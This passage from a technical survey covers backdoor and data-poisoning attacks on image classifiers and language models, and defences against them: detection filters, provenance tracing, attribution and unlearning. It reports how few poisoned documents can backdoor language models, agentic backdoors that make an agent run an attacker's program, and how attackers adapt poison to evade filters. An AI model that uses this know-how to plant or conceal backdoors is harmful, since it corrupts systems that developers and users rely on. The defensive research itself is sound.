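where s_j is its similarity to the verified image j, and τ determines how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes images with a score of at least 0.5.

Each attack poisoned 1% of the training data:

| Attack | Attack success before | After SAGE and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
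| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

Narcissus uses an optimised trigger, and the other three attacks choose which images to poison for the greatest effect. SAGE weakened all four backdoors but removed none completely. Another method, FLARE, lowered attack success to 5–10%, but it deleted so much data that the retrained models classified only 46–55% of clean images correctly.

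SAGE did much better against attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and cut the attack success rate to 5% or less. Of the images it removed, 35–51% were clean, but these made up at most about 1% of the dataset.

The verified clean images may be hard to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and subtle changes. SAGE also made fewer mistakes when the verified images included equal numbers from each class. It wrongly removed about 200 clean images, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when the verified images came from random classes.

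So the advantage of hidden states depends on the poison. They work very well for patches and fixed phrases that occur only in the poisoned examples, less well when clean examples share part of the trigger, and sometimes not at all when the poisoned examples have no common pattern.

### Filtering the data before training

A defender can also search before training, when there is no model or bad output to examine. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do this in *TraceGuard* for models trained on images paired with text. They reason that an attacker can make each poisoned example look normal, but the examples must still all push the model in the same direction to have an effect. TraceGuard therefore looks for patterns across the whole dataset, such as phrases that recur with unrelated images, or examples whose closest neighbours by image differ from those by text. It then removes examples that rank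 highly on several of these measures.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Losing 5.4% of the clean data may be acceptable, but precision can be very low. If 1,000 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, TraceGuard would remove 984 poisoned and about 5,350 clean examples at these rates, a precision of 16%. After training on the filtered data, the attack success rate was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks.

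One exception is the ToxicTextCLIP attack. TraceGuard found 91.3% of its poison, yet attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate comparison, attack success was still 79.0% when the researchers deleted only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had detected, but fell to 1.6% when they deleted all of the poison. By contrast, the 16% of poison that TracIn missed was not enough to sustain the science-question backdoor, so the recall needed to remove a backdoor depends on the attack.

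TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the data from single-source datasets with no poison in them, and 20% from a mixture of sources. Finding a set of suspect examples is therefore not evidence that anyone attacked the data. The filter missed the poison from one attack, BadCLIP++, at all four poison rates the researchers tried below 5%.

They also tested attackers who adapt to the filter. Wording the target text of one attack in two different ways cut the filter's recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised attack success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In a different attack, changing both images and text cut recall to 1%, but even without a filter the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 8%. Hiding the poison sometimes removes most of the attack's effect, as the reasoning behind TraceGuard predicts, but not always. Attackers can also design poisoned examples to escape influence-based detection.

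### From recall in a test to a guarantee

In these experiments, the researchers could calculate recall because they had planted the poison themselves. A defender with a real backdoored model can't, and has to assume that the attack resembles the ones tested. Averages are a poor basis for this assumption, because a mean recall of 98.4% over 19 attacks is the expected recall against an attacker who picks one of them at random. A real attacker would prefer ToxicTextCLIP or something newer.

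In the database example, every forged row that helped put Dana on the list had to appear in the polynomial, no matter how clever the forger was. None of the searches here offers a comparable guarantee of finding the poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues' guarantee comes closest, but the defender can't tell from the data whether its assumption holds.

The tests show that a search can find most of the poisoned examples for a range of known attacks, using far less computation than testing groups at random. That is enough to be useful, because a defender who has triggered inputs can check the result without knowing the recall. They can delete the examples the search flagged, retrain or replay the training run, and measure the attack success rate. If it falls to the level of a model trained without the poison, the search found enough, even if it missed some poisoned examples and flagged many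 clean ones.

The defender can estimate that level roughly from the error rate on the same inputs without the trigger. The check covers only the trigger the defender knows about, so a second backdoor could remain in the retrained model. A defender who filters the data before any attack has no triggered inputs to test.

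## Tracing records to their source: OriginBlame

A search through a trained model can only estimate which examples are poisoned. The pipeline that prepares the data before training is much more like a database query. The developer collects documents, filters them, joins them with other tables and cuts them into pieces. After most of these steps, each training example still depends on only a few input records, so a program can record exactly which ones. Someone who finds one poisoned example could then look up who supplied it and what else that supplier contributed.

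In practice, developers usually lose this information because tokenising programs pack many documents into one long file of tokens, without the authors' names. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that keeps each record linked to its authors. The tool takes authorship from the original source, such as the edit history of a Wikipedia page, and carries it through the pipeline. It can't work out who wrote a text if the source doesn't record it. This tracking is similar to where-provenance, but for whole records instead of copied cells.

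### From an author to a set of records

OriginBlame keeps three linked lists:

- authors, each with a name, an email address and a mark that shows whether the author has withdrawn
- sections, which are source files or parts of them, each with its authors, licence and year
- output records, each with a hash of its content and the sections it came from

The developer adds one line of code where the pipeline writes a record to disk. OriginBlame then hashes the record and stores the hash with the current sources. Records that a filter has already removed get no entry. If the pipeline splits a page into several records, each one gets that page as its source, and a record that combines two pages gets both.

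A query can follow these links from a record to its sections and then to their authors, or from an author to all the records that came from that author's sections. The second query finds the records to delete when an author withdraws. A record with several authors is included if any one of them withdraws. A provenance polynomial would represent this rule by multiplying the authors' tokens.

For packed tokens, a separate index lists the documents in order with the number of tokens in each. If the first three documents have 300, 450 and 200 tokens, the second one occupies positions 301 to 750. When that document's author withdraws, OriginBlame produces the list 0, 1, 0, which a deletion method can use directly.

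### Tests on Wikipedia

Xue tested the tool on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the contributor HuangQQ had worked on 99. Deleting all 10,000 pages to remove HuangQQ's work would delete 101 times as many pages as necessary. For InternetArchiveBot, which had worked on 7,953 of the pages, the factor is only 1.3. The abstract describes this as a reduction from 101 to 1.3, but the two figures are for different contributors, and both measure excess deletion without OriginBlame.

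Deleting the entire dataset is also a very weak baseline. A more serious problem is that every page by the four contributors Xue tested also had other authors. Deleting 80% of the pages because a bot once edited them would destroy a lot of other authors' work. Line-by-line authorship records help avoid this. Xue used them for 1,000 Linux kernel source files and found that deleting whole files to remove Linus Torvalds's contributions would delete nine times as many lines as necessary.

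On the Wikipedia data, OriginBlame's tracking slowed one common processing framework by 1.3–4.0% and another by 2.1–19.0%. The second framework slowed by up to 41% on the kernel files, which are quicker to process. Finding one author's records among about 220,000 in the Wikipedia data took 80 milliseconds. Developers have to set up the tracking before they process the data, because OriginBlame can't add provenance to an existing dataset.

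Editing a record changes its hash and breaks the link to its source. To repair the link, OriginBlame looks for old records with similar meaning and copies their sources. In a test where Xue altered, deleted or added about a fifth of the lines, exact and approximate matching together recovered 96–98% of the links. Approximate matches don't give exact provenance, though, and an attacker might be able to write a poisoned record that gets attributed to an innocent author.

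### Deleting the records from a trained model

Xue also fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on questions and answers generated from 10,000 of the pages, then tried to remove three contributors' data with two fast heuristic methods. One method, NPO, made the model worse at predicting the data it was supposed to keep, raising its perplexity on that data from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 (lower is better). Removing the same number of random records raised it to 7.4 or 7.5.

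The right set did less damage than a random one, but a random set is an easy baseline to beat. For two of the three contributors, a coarser selection of everything from co-written pages did even less damage. The contributors' data also wasn't fully removed. After NPO, the model could still complete 50–88% of the deleted answers from partial prompts, compared with 76% before any deletion. The second method, RMU, removed almost nothing. Each test was run only once, and none of the data was poisoned.

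A developer who wants an exact deletion can instead pass OriginBlame's set to a replay or a full retraining.

### From one poisoned example to the rest

Suppose an account contributed 600 of 50,000 training examples, and 500 of the 600 are poisoned. A defender who has confirmed one poisoned example can look up the account it came from and mark all 600 of that account's examples. This gives 100% recall and 83% precision, even if the original search found almost nothing.

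The attacker can avoid this by spreading the poisoned examples over more accounts. Suppose a search finds each poisoned example with probability 10%, independently of the others, and the defender checks the results and traces every confirmed example. If each account has m poisoned examples, it escapes detection with probability 0.9ᵐ, so the expected recall is 1 − 0.9ᵐ.

| Accounts sharing 500 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples per account | Expected recall after tracing |
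|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 5 | 41% |
| 500 | 1 | 10% |

Tracing can therefore make a poor search very good if the attacker reuses each account many times, but it adds nothing when each account has only one example. The independence assumption is also optimistic, since a search that misses one poisoned example from an account will probably miss similar ones.

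If an innocent website reprints a poisoned document, the copy has a different source, so it survives when the defender deletes the attacker's records. The defender can easily find exact copies because they have the same hash, but changing one character changes the hash. Deduplication can make this worse. If the pipeline keeps the reprint and discards the original along with its source, the trace leads to the innocent website.

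Attackers can also put their text on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied poison posted as public comments. Of the web pages sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting makes feasible. A record of each page's address would lead to up to 250 unrelated website owners, not to the attacker.

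### How many documents an attacker needs

The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues, who tested it on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

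Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reported that a reliable backdoor with a multi-part trigger required 3% poisoned fine-tuning data in a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% in one with 30 billion.

Later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data to follow instructions and use a command line. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoor survives such training. With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the data) and a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of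 prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Larger models were again no safer. But when the trigger was a rare string, the attack on the largest model worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that were enough for gibberish. Although this result comes from a single training run, it would be a mistake to treat 250 as a universal threshold.

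Clean data can also help a backdoor take hold. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists generated without the instruction, from prompts that didn't mention Michael, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of prompts containing the name in German. Their explanation is that the model learns from the clean lists that the name makes the difference, and without them has no reason to connect German with the name rather than with the task. A minimum amount of poisoned data was still necessary.

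This makes it harder to identify the source of the poisoned data. Suppose one supplier provided the poisoned lists and another provided the clean ones. Removing either supplier's data would prevent the backdoor, so a replay test would implicate both equally. Training a model on the attacker's data alone would not produce the backdoor, so that test would not identify the attacker either.

### Scores for whole contributors

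If the developer knows who supplied each example, an attribution method can score contributors instead of single examples. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) does this for organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. Like TracIn, it compares the gradients of each training example with those of the misclassified input, but it uses cosine similarity. A contributor's score is the average similarity of its k most similar examples.

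Averaging over all of a contributor's examples would hide a small amount of poison. If a contributor has 10 poisoned examples with a similarity of 0.8 and 990 clean ones with 0.1, the overall average is 0.107, barely above the 0.1 of a contributor with only ordinary examples. The average of the top ten is 0.8. But with a small k, a few unusual but honest examples can make an innocent contributor look guilty.

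An alternative is to delete one contributor's data and check whether the error disappears, but this fails if two contributors hold copies of the same poisoned data. For a given model, a similarity score doesn't depend on how many copies exist, so both contributors still score highly. Rose and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. This seems reasonable for a group of ten hospitals, but not for a website where anyone can open a thousand accounts.

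### Matching text and supporting text

When nobody has recorded the sources, a defender can start from the model's output and look for similar text in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that *OLMoTrace*, which looks for exact matches, searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. The system uses an index of the text that follows every position in the training data, sorted as in a dictionary. The longest match for a passage must be next to the place where the passage would belong in this order, so the system can look there without scanning the rest.

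This could work very well for Hu and colleagues' attack, because every poisoned document contains the same web address in its malicious command. It would be much less useful against the gibberish attack, where each poisoned document contains different random tokens. Small changes also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code split long passages into short fragments that occur in many files, so the true source no longer ranked first.

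In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) instead rank documents by how well they support an answer. They trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then asked questions about the contents. Some variants were decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A ranking model trained on other answers with known sources put a correct source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. For indirectly worded questions, the figures were only 17.7% and 12.0%. A defender facing an unknown backdoor may also have no examples with known sources for training such a model.

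Both papers warn against treating the documents they find as causes of the output. A sentence about the Space Needle may match ten training documents, and deleting any one of them would probably not change the output. In the *DataDignity* tests, paraphrases of the original article also count as correct sources, so a high score doesn't show which version the model learned the fact from. Finding that out would require removing the document and retraining.

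Text search can also miss records that caused an output. The lists of numbers that made Clarke and colleagues' model answer in German contained no German words, so neither kind of text search could connect a German answer to them, although removing the lists would have prevented that answer.

### Datascope: exact values for a simpler model

Datascope combines a trace of the pipeline with an estimate of each record's effect on the model. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) attaches a provenance polynomial to each training example. If a pipeline turns one photograph, *a*, into several rotated copies, each copy has the polynomial *a*. If it joins a customer record, *a*, with a shop record, *b*, the joined record has the polynomial *ab*.

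To measure a record's importance, they use the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding the record over subsets of the other records:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of records, S runs over all subsets without record i, u measures the behaviour of a model trained on a subset, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as S.

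The Shapley value handles redundancy better than the leave-one-out effect. Suppose either of two poisoned records is enough for a backdoor, so u is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing one record leaves u at 1, but adding it to the empty set changes u from 0 to 1, so each record has a Shapley value of 1/2. But with 500 such records, each has a value of only 0.002, so an attacker can still lower each record's score by adding more poison.

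Computing Shapley values for a general model can require training on exponentially many subsets. Datascope replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input from the most similar training examples. If the classifier uses only the closest example, a training example affects the label only in subsets that contain no closer example. Datascope can count these subsets without trying them all. For the common pipelines above, this gives exact values in polynomial time, up to 10,000 times faster than methods that sample subsets and retrain the model.

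Some pipeline steps, such as rescaling a column by its minimum and maximum, depend on the whole dataset. For these steps, Datascope uses the full dataset's statistics even when evaluating a subset. Karlaš and colleagues expect this to cause little error in large datasets, and recommend the slower sampling methods when either approximation fails.

The Datascope experiments covered wrong labels and unfair predictions, not backdoors. A defender could apply it to backdoors by setting u to the rate at which triggered inputs get the attacker's label, and could score each supplier directly by joining the training data with a table of suppliers. But the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier that stands in for the real model. If that classifier compares raw pixels, the closest match to a stop sign with a yellow square may be a stop sign without one, so the classifier may not have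 the backdoor at all.

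## When only part of the poison is removed

Searches and source records often identify only some of the poisoned examples. Deleting those may change nothing, even if the deletion is exact, because the model still learns the backdoor from the rest.

The one-parameter model from the discussion of PrIU shows how little poison may be enough. Its parameter w is the response to the trigger. It starts at 0, and every poisoned example pulls it towards 1. Suppose training takes one example at a time with a step size of 0.001. Each poisoned example then closes 0.1% of the gap between w and 1, while clean examples leave w alone. After 100 passes over data with k poisoned examples,

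w = 1 − 0.999^(100k)

| Poisoned examples left | Response to the trigger |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 |

Deleting 450 of the 500 poisoned examples lowers the response by less than 1%. Almost all of the benefit comes from deleting the last 50.

### Retraining with some of the poison still in the data

Goel and colleagues call this problem corrective unlearning. The developer has identified only some of the manipulated data but wants the model that training would have produced without any of it. Goel and colleagues assume the developer has carefully checked a random sample of the dataset, so the known poison is a random sample of all the poison.

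In their main backdoor test, they turned a few pixels white in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images and gave them all the same label. They then varied the share of the poison that the developer knew from 10% to 100%. Retraining without the known poison did not improve results on triggered images when that share was below 80%, so about 100 remaining poisoned images were enough to sustain the backdoor. The trends were similar when they poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the data instead of 1%.

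Wrong labels without a trigger gave a different result. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as the developer identified more of the swapped images. This is probably because the training data also includes correctly labelled cats and dogs, so each deletion increases the proportion of correct labels. A trigger that appears only in poisoned images has no clean examples to counteract it.

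Even among backdoors, the effect of a partial deletion varies a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data, 550 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and retrained small networks after removing a known share of the poisoned images. The table gives the attack success rate for several triggers: a white square, a noise image blended into the picture, a slight warp, and faint stripes.

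| Images and trigger | Nothing deleted | 10% deleted | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 100% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Digits, stripes | 93% | 93.6% | 90.7% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| Digits, warp | 59% | 63.2% | 50.7% | 42.3% | 0.5% |
| Clothing, square | 93% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 0.6% |
| Clothing, noise | 77% | 70.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% | 2.7% |
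| Clothing, stripes | 72% | 62.9% | 39.0% | 13.4% | 1.7% |

Deleting half of the poisoned examples hardly weakens the square trigger but removes most of the effect of the trigger that uses stripes on clothing. Triggers that the network learns less reliably seem to need a larger share of their poisoned examples to work.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried exact deletion on a classifier with fixed random features. Exact deletion matched retraining in all 96 cases, so it left the backdoor in place whenever retraining did.

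### Failure with all of the poison in hand

When the defender knows all of the poison, retraining without it works, but faster substitutes may not. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these substitutes with up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. They supplied the complete set of poisoned examples, so any failure was in removing the poison's effects rather than in finding the poison.

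The backdoor test used GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The trigger was the word "Disney", and the poison was up to 355 training reviews that contained the word and had altered answers. None of the deletion methods tried on this model removed the backdoor.

The results depended on the attack. In another test, 1,250 poisoned images lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the same method generally failed against poison designed to make the model misclassify one particular image. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of deletion methods, also found that how well these methods worked against known poison varied with the type and setting of the attack.

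Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test for traces of deleted data that don't affect accuracy. They added random noise to 750 training images and recorded it. After deletion, they measured how closely the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each original image aligned with the noise added to that image. The average should be about 0 for a model that never saw the noise. Its size fell only from 0.35 before deletion to 0.23 after further training on the clean data with noisy gradient steps. However, a standard test of whether the model had seen the images suggested that most of the eight deletion methods had worked.

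The one-parameter model shows why continued training can fail where retraining succeeds. Clean examples never change w, so a retrained model stays at its starting value of w = 0, while a backdoored model stays at w = 1 however long it trains on clean data. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose a similar explanation for real networks, in which poison shifts the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect. They found this pattern in a linear regression. They also found that removing poison required larger parameter changes than removing random clean data, and larger changes would take more training steps.

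One could instead use gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poisoned examples. But their gradient is almost zero when w is close to 1, so the first steps barely change w. The steps grow as w moves away from 1, and w passes 0 unless someone stops the process in time. In the accuracy test, gradient ascent reduced the classifier to random guessing.

### Editing one layer

Some methods do much better than retraining when most of the poison is unknown. Goel and colleagues found this for Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. To find them, it compares how sensitive the loss is to each parameter on the two sets. With only 10% of the poison known, SSD restored correct answers on triggered images. It took 1.8 minutes, while retraining took 50.

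If a model is retrained without the known poison, it learns the backdoor again from the poison that remains. SSD uses the known poison to find which parameters the backdoor depends on, so a small sample can be enough. This works if the backdoor depends on only a few parameters. In Goel and colleagues' backdoored model, some parameters were about 800 times as important for the poison as for the other data. When cat and dog labels were swapped instead, the highest ratio was below 200, and SSD didn't help at all.

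SSD also lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) made the method less sensitive to outliers, which reduced the average accuracy loss in the paper's tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried a more direct edit on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They poisoned 450 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and assumed that the defender knew 45 of them. At one layer of the network, they compared activations for the known poison with those for clean images to find the directions in which the two groups differed most, relative to the normal variation among clean images. A difference of 5 therefore counts for more in a direction where clean images typically vary by 1 than in one where they vary by 10. The edit removes the strongest of these directions from the layer's activations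 and requires no gradient steps.

They used validation data to choose the layer, picking a middle layer for the square and the warp and the last layer for the noise. The comparison includes a simplified version of SalUn, which trains the model to give random wrong labels to the known poison while keeping the right labels on other images. SalUn changes only the half of the parameters with the largest gradients on the known poison.

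| Method | Poison known | Square | Noise | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 94.6% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| Retraining | 100% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Retraining | 25% | 94.3% | 99.9% | 70.2% |
| Retraining | 10% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% |
| Continued training | 100% | 68.9% | 96.3% | 21.9% |
| Layer edit | 100% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Layer edit | 10% | 1.5% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| SalUn | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

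With 45 known images, the edit came close to the result of retraining without any poison, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points. SalUn suppressed the backdoor even more but lowered accuracy by about one point. The row for continued training is consistent with Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that a fast method can fail even when all of the poison has been identified.

### The trigger in the earlier layers

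To test whether the trigger was still in the network, Bhattacharjee and colleagues froze the hidden layers and trained a new final layer on the poisoned dataset. With the features from just before an edit to the last layer, the attack success rate returned to 94% for the square, 100% for the noise and 73% for the warp. With features from a network that had never been trained on the poison, the rates were 1.5%, 58% and 2.4%. The noise result is weaker evidence because even a clean network's features allow the new layer to detect the noise in more than half of the images.

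They also trained each whole network for a few more steps, with 120 clean and 8 poisoned images in each batch. The next table gives the attack success rate for the edit that worked best on each trigger.

| Trigger | Network | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Never poisoned | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Square | Middle-layer edit | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| Square | SalUn | 0% | 1% | 87% | 91% |
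| Noise | Never poisoned | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
| Noise | Last-layer edit | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | SalUn | 0% | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| Warp | Never poisoned | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |
| Warp | Middle-layer edit | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| Warp | SalUn | 2% | 2% | 6% | 38% |

The edited networks relearned the backdoor faster than the clean network learned it. After one training step, a new trigger of the same type worked on at most 6% of images, so the edit had not made these networks quick to learn triggers in general.

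But how quickly the backdoor returns depends on the method and the trigger. After edits to the last layer, one training step brought attack success back to at least 76% for all three triggers, though for the square the edit had left it at about 40%. The middle-layer edit worked much better on the square, and the attack then took up to five steps to return. After SalUn, the network relearned the warp no faster than a clean network did, even though a new final layer trained on its features restored the attack to about 80%. So a trace in the hidden layers doesn't always mean that a few training steps will bring the backdoor back.

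### Why output tests can't prove removal

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that no test of a model's outputs can show that the hidden information is gone. Let f be the backdoored network, and let h_f(x) be the features in its last hidden layer for an input x. Let g be a model that passes the test, such as one trained without any poison:

g(x) = V h_g(x) + b

Now put the hidden layers of both networks side by side in a third model, and give the features from f a weight of zero:

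g̃(x) = V h_g(x) + 0 · h_f(x) + b = g(x)

The third model gives the same output as g on every input, so no test that uses only outputs can distinguish the two. But the third model contains all the features of the backdoored network. Anyone with access to its parameters can train a new final layer on those features and recover whatever they encoded. A training step on poisoned images can also start to reconnect the features, because a weight of zero can still have a large gradient.

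The construction assumes that the model can have an extra set of hidden features and that the tester doesn't know what the hidden layers compute. If the features are fixed and known, as in a written network, enough outputs can determine the remaining weights. The proof also doesn't show that real deletion methods leave information behind, so the experiments have to establish that.

A simpler example is a digit classifier that is supposed to forget the digit 3. Deleting its output for 3 stops it from ever giving that answer but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. In a comparison of 14 methods on this task, almost all lowered the accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, so their scores on this measure were too similar to distinguish them.

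A network that has never seen a 3 still has features for curves and strokes that help to recognise one, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare an unlearned model's hidden layers with those of several models retrained without the forgotten data, rather than requiring that no recognisable information remain. One test linearly maps a model's hidden features back to those of the original model, then measures how often the original final layer recognises a 3. The rate was between 47% and 71% for the retrained models. It was 97% after deleting the output and 95% after SalUn, so these methods had left too much information. It was below 20% after the layer edits, so they had removed more than retraining would. None of the heuristic methods fell within the retrained range on every test.

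One recommendation is to check every layer. In the digit experiment, a linear test at the edited layer found almost no difference between 3s and other digits, but the same kind of test found a clear difference one layer later. Even if every layer passes a chosen set of tests, another test might still find the information.

The comparison is useful for research, but a defender can rarely make it because it requires several models retrained without any of the poison. A defender who could train even one of these could use that model instead.

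### Whether suppression is enough

If the weights never change again, the defender can largely ignore what the model's hidden layers contain and consider only what the model does. The third model in the proof is then as safe to use as g, because the two behave identically on every input.

The reply is weaker for a real edit, because its outputs aren't identical to those of a clean model. After the edit, the noise trigger still worked on 7.8% of images, and an attacker who can try many images may need only one success. The edit also failed in one of ten further settings, leaving an average attack success rate of 44.5% when Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the noise trigger and raised the share of poisoned images to 5%.

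Further training is the bigger risk, because a developer who later updates the model on the same dataset would train on the 405 poisoned images that nobody has found. A batch of 128 images would contain about one poisoned image on average. The experiment used eight per batch, so the backdoor might return more slowly, but a normal update takes far more than ten steps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor returns during training on clean data alone.

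The risk that an attacker will poison a later update is a less convincing reason to insist on complete removal. The network that had never been poisoned also learned to respond to the noise trigger on 88% of images within five steps, so removing every trace of the old backdoor would give little protection against such an attacker.

Suppression therefore seems reasonable as a quick measure for a deployed model, or as a lasting one if nobody will train the model again and the attack's remaining success rate is low enough. Otherwise the defender still needs to find the rest of the poison.

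### Finding the rest and retraining

The known poison can help find the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored every other training image by how strongly it activated the directions they had found for the layer edit. They then removed the highest-scoring images along with the 45 known ones and retrained the network, which took about three minutes.

The experiments used two rules for how many images to remove. The first removes the 675 highest-scoring images, which is 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, so it assumes the defender knows the poison rate. The second removes images that score above a cutoff that about 90% of the known poisoned images would exceed. Recall in the table is measured on the 405 poisoned images unknown to the defender.

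| Trigger | Rule | Images flagged | Recall | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Top 675 | 675 | 97% | about 11 | 1.0% |
| Square | Cutoff | 366 | 90% | about 39 | 1.3% |
| Noise | Top 675 | 675 | 100% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Noise | Cutoff | 362 | 89% | about 45 | 88.6% |
| Warp | Top 675 | 675 | 68% | about 130 | 17.1% |
| Warp | Cutoff | 2,060 | 90% | about 40 | 3.0% |

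Retraining removed the square and warp triggers but left the noise trigger working on most images, even though recall was almost the same for all three. As with the searches described earlier, the recall needed to remove a backdoor varies from one backdoor to another.

The first rule beat the layer edit on the square and noise triggers but not on the warp, where the edit had reached an attack success rate of 5.5%. The second rule beat the edit on the warp. A defender with triggered images could try both rules and keep whichever network had the lower attack success rate. Low precision did little harm here. Even when more than 80% of the 2,060 flagged images were clean, the retrained network classified 92.7% of clean test images correctly, about as many as before.

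Networks retrained with the first rule also relearned the square and the noise about as slowly as a network that had never seen the poison. This is good evidence that the method removed these two backdoors from the hidden layers as well.

The number of poisoned examples left may matter more than the share removed, as Souly and colleagues' results on language models suggest. If a backdoor needs more than c poisoned examples and the attacker inserted m, the defender needs a recall of at least

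1 − c/m

If 40 poisoned images are too few to sustain a backdoor, the defender must find 82% of the poisoned images when the attacker inserted 225, 91% when the attacker inserted 450, and 98% when the attacker inserted 2,250. These figures are only a rough guide, because some poisoned images are more effective than others and a search may miss mostly the weak ones.

An attacker can raise the recall a defense needs by adding more poison, but this can also make the poison easier to find. ABL, a method that uses no known poison, marks images that the network learns unusually quickly. With the square trigger and 1% of the images poisoned, only 0.2% of the images it marked were poisoned. In a single run with 10% poisoned, all of the marked images were. The search based on known poison also worked well at different poisoning rates. With 10% of the poison known, it cut the attack success rate to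 1.2% or less for both the square and the noise, whether the attacker had poisoned 0.5% or 5% of the training images. Retraining without the search left the success rate at 92% or more in all four cases.

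## Backdoors that inspection of the data or the model can miss

The searches described so far mostly worked when the poisoned examples shared an unusual feature, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase. Poisoned examples don't have to share such a feature, and under certain conditions a backdoor is provably impossible to recognise. However, some of the strongest results of this kind don't apply to poisoned data.

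### Hats on cats

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else. The hat is therefore a trigger, but it could pass for a natural feature, because every altered image still had the correct label and cats do sometimes wear hats in photographs.

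Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers has a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. By most definitions these are backdoors, even though the training data contains no poisoned examples.

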